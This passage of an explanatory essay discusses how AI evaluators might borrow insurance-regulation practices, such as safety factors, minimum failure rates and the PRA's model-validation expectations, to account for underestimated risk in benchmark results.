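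AI evaluators might make a simple allowance for underestimated risk by multiplying the failure rate they measured. Yu and colleagues suggest borrowing the safety factors that engineers use and treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in real use. With a factor of three, a measured rate of 2% would become 6%. But if a rare failure never appeared in testing, its rate would stay at zero whatever the factor. A minimum rate, like the 0.03% that banks use, would at least keep the rate above zero. The measured rate also isn't always a lower bound, because a test full of provocative prompts can produce a higher failure rate than ordinary use.

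The PRA would also want a justification for the factor of three, since it doesn't accept a simple percentage increase without one. Yu and colleagues propose that evaluators base the margin on experts' views of how much worse failures could plausibly become in real use, which would be a first step toward justifying the number.

Some of the PRA's other expectations would work for AI with little change, because they don't depend on money:

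- An insurer that leaves out several small items has to consider their combined effect, and can't simply argue that each one is too small to matter.
- If it removes unusual events from its data, it must allow for them to happen again unless it has shown that they can't.
- If it buys a model from another company, it can't rely only on the seller's general checks and has to test whether the model covers its own risks. An insurer with a model of earthquake damage, for instance, must also account for the tsunami that might follow.

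Under the last of these, the pharmacy chain would have to test a chatbot on its own customers' questions, whatever its general safety grade.

The historical method may be the easiest of the three for AI developers to adapt, because they can count surprises without estimating the damage from each one. Suppose a developer has released twelve models, and after three of those releases it discovered a serious kind of failure that none of its tests had covered. It could print "3 of 12" beside the next model's score. This number would be little help in predicting how severe the next surprise might be, and a developer that never looked for failures after release could report zero. An outside reviewer would therefore have to check how hard each developer had searched.
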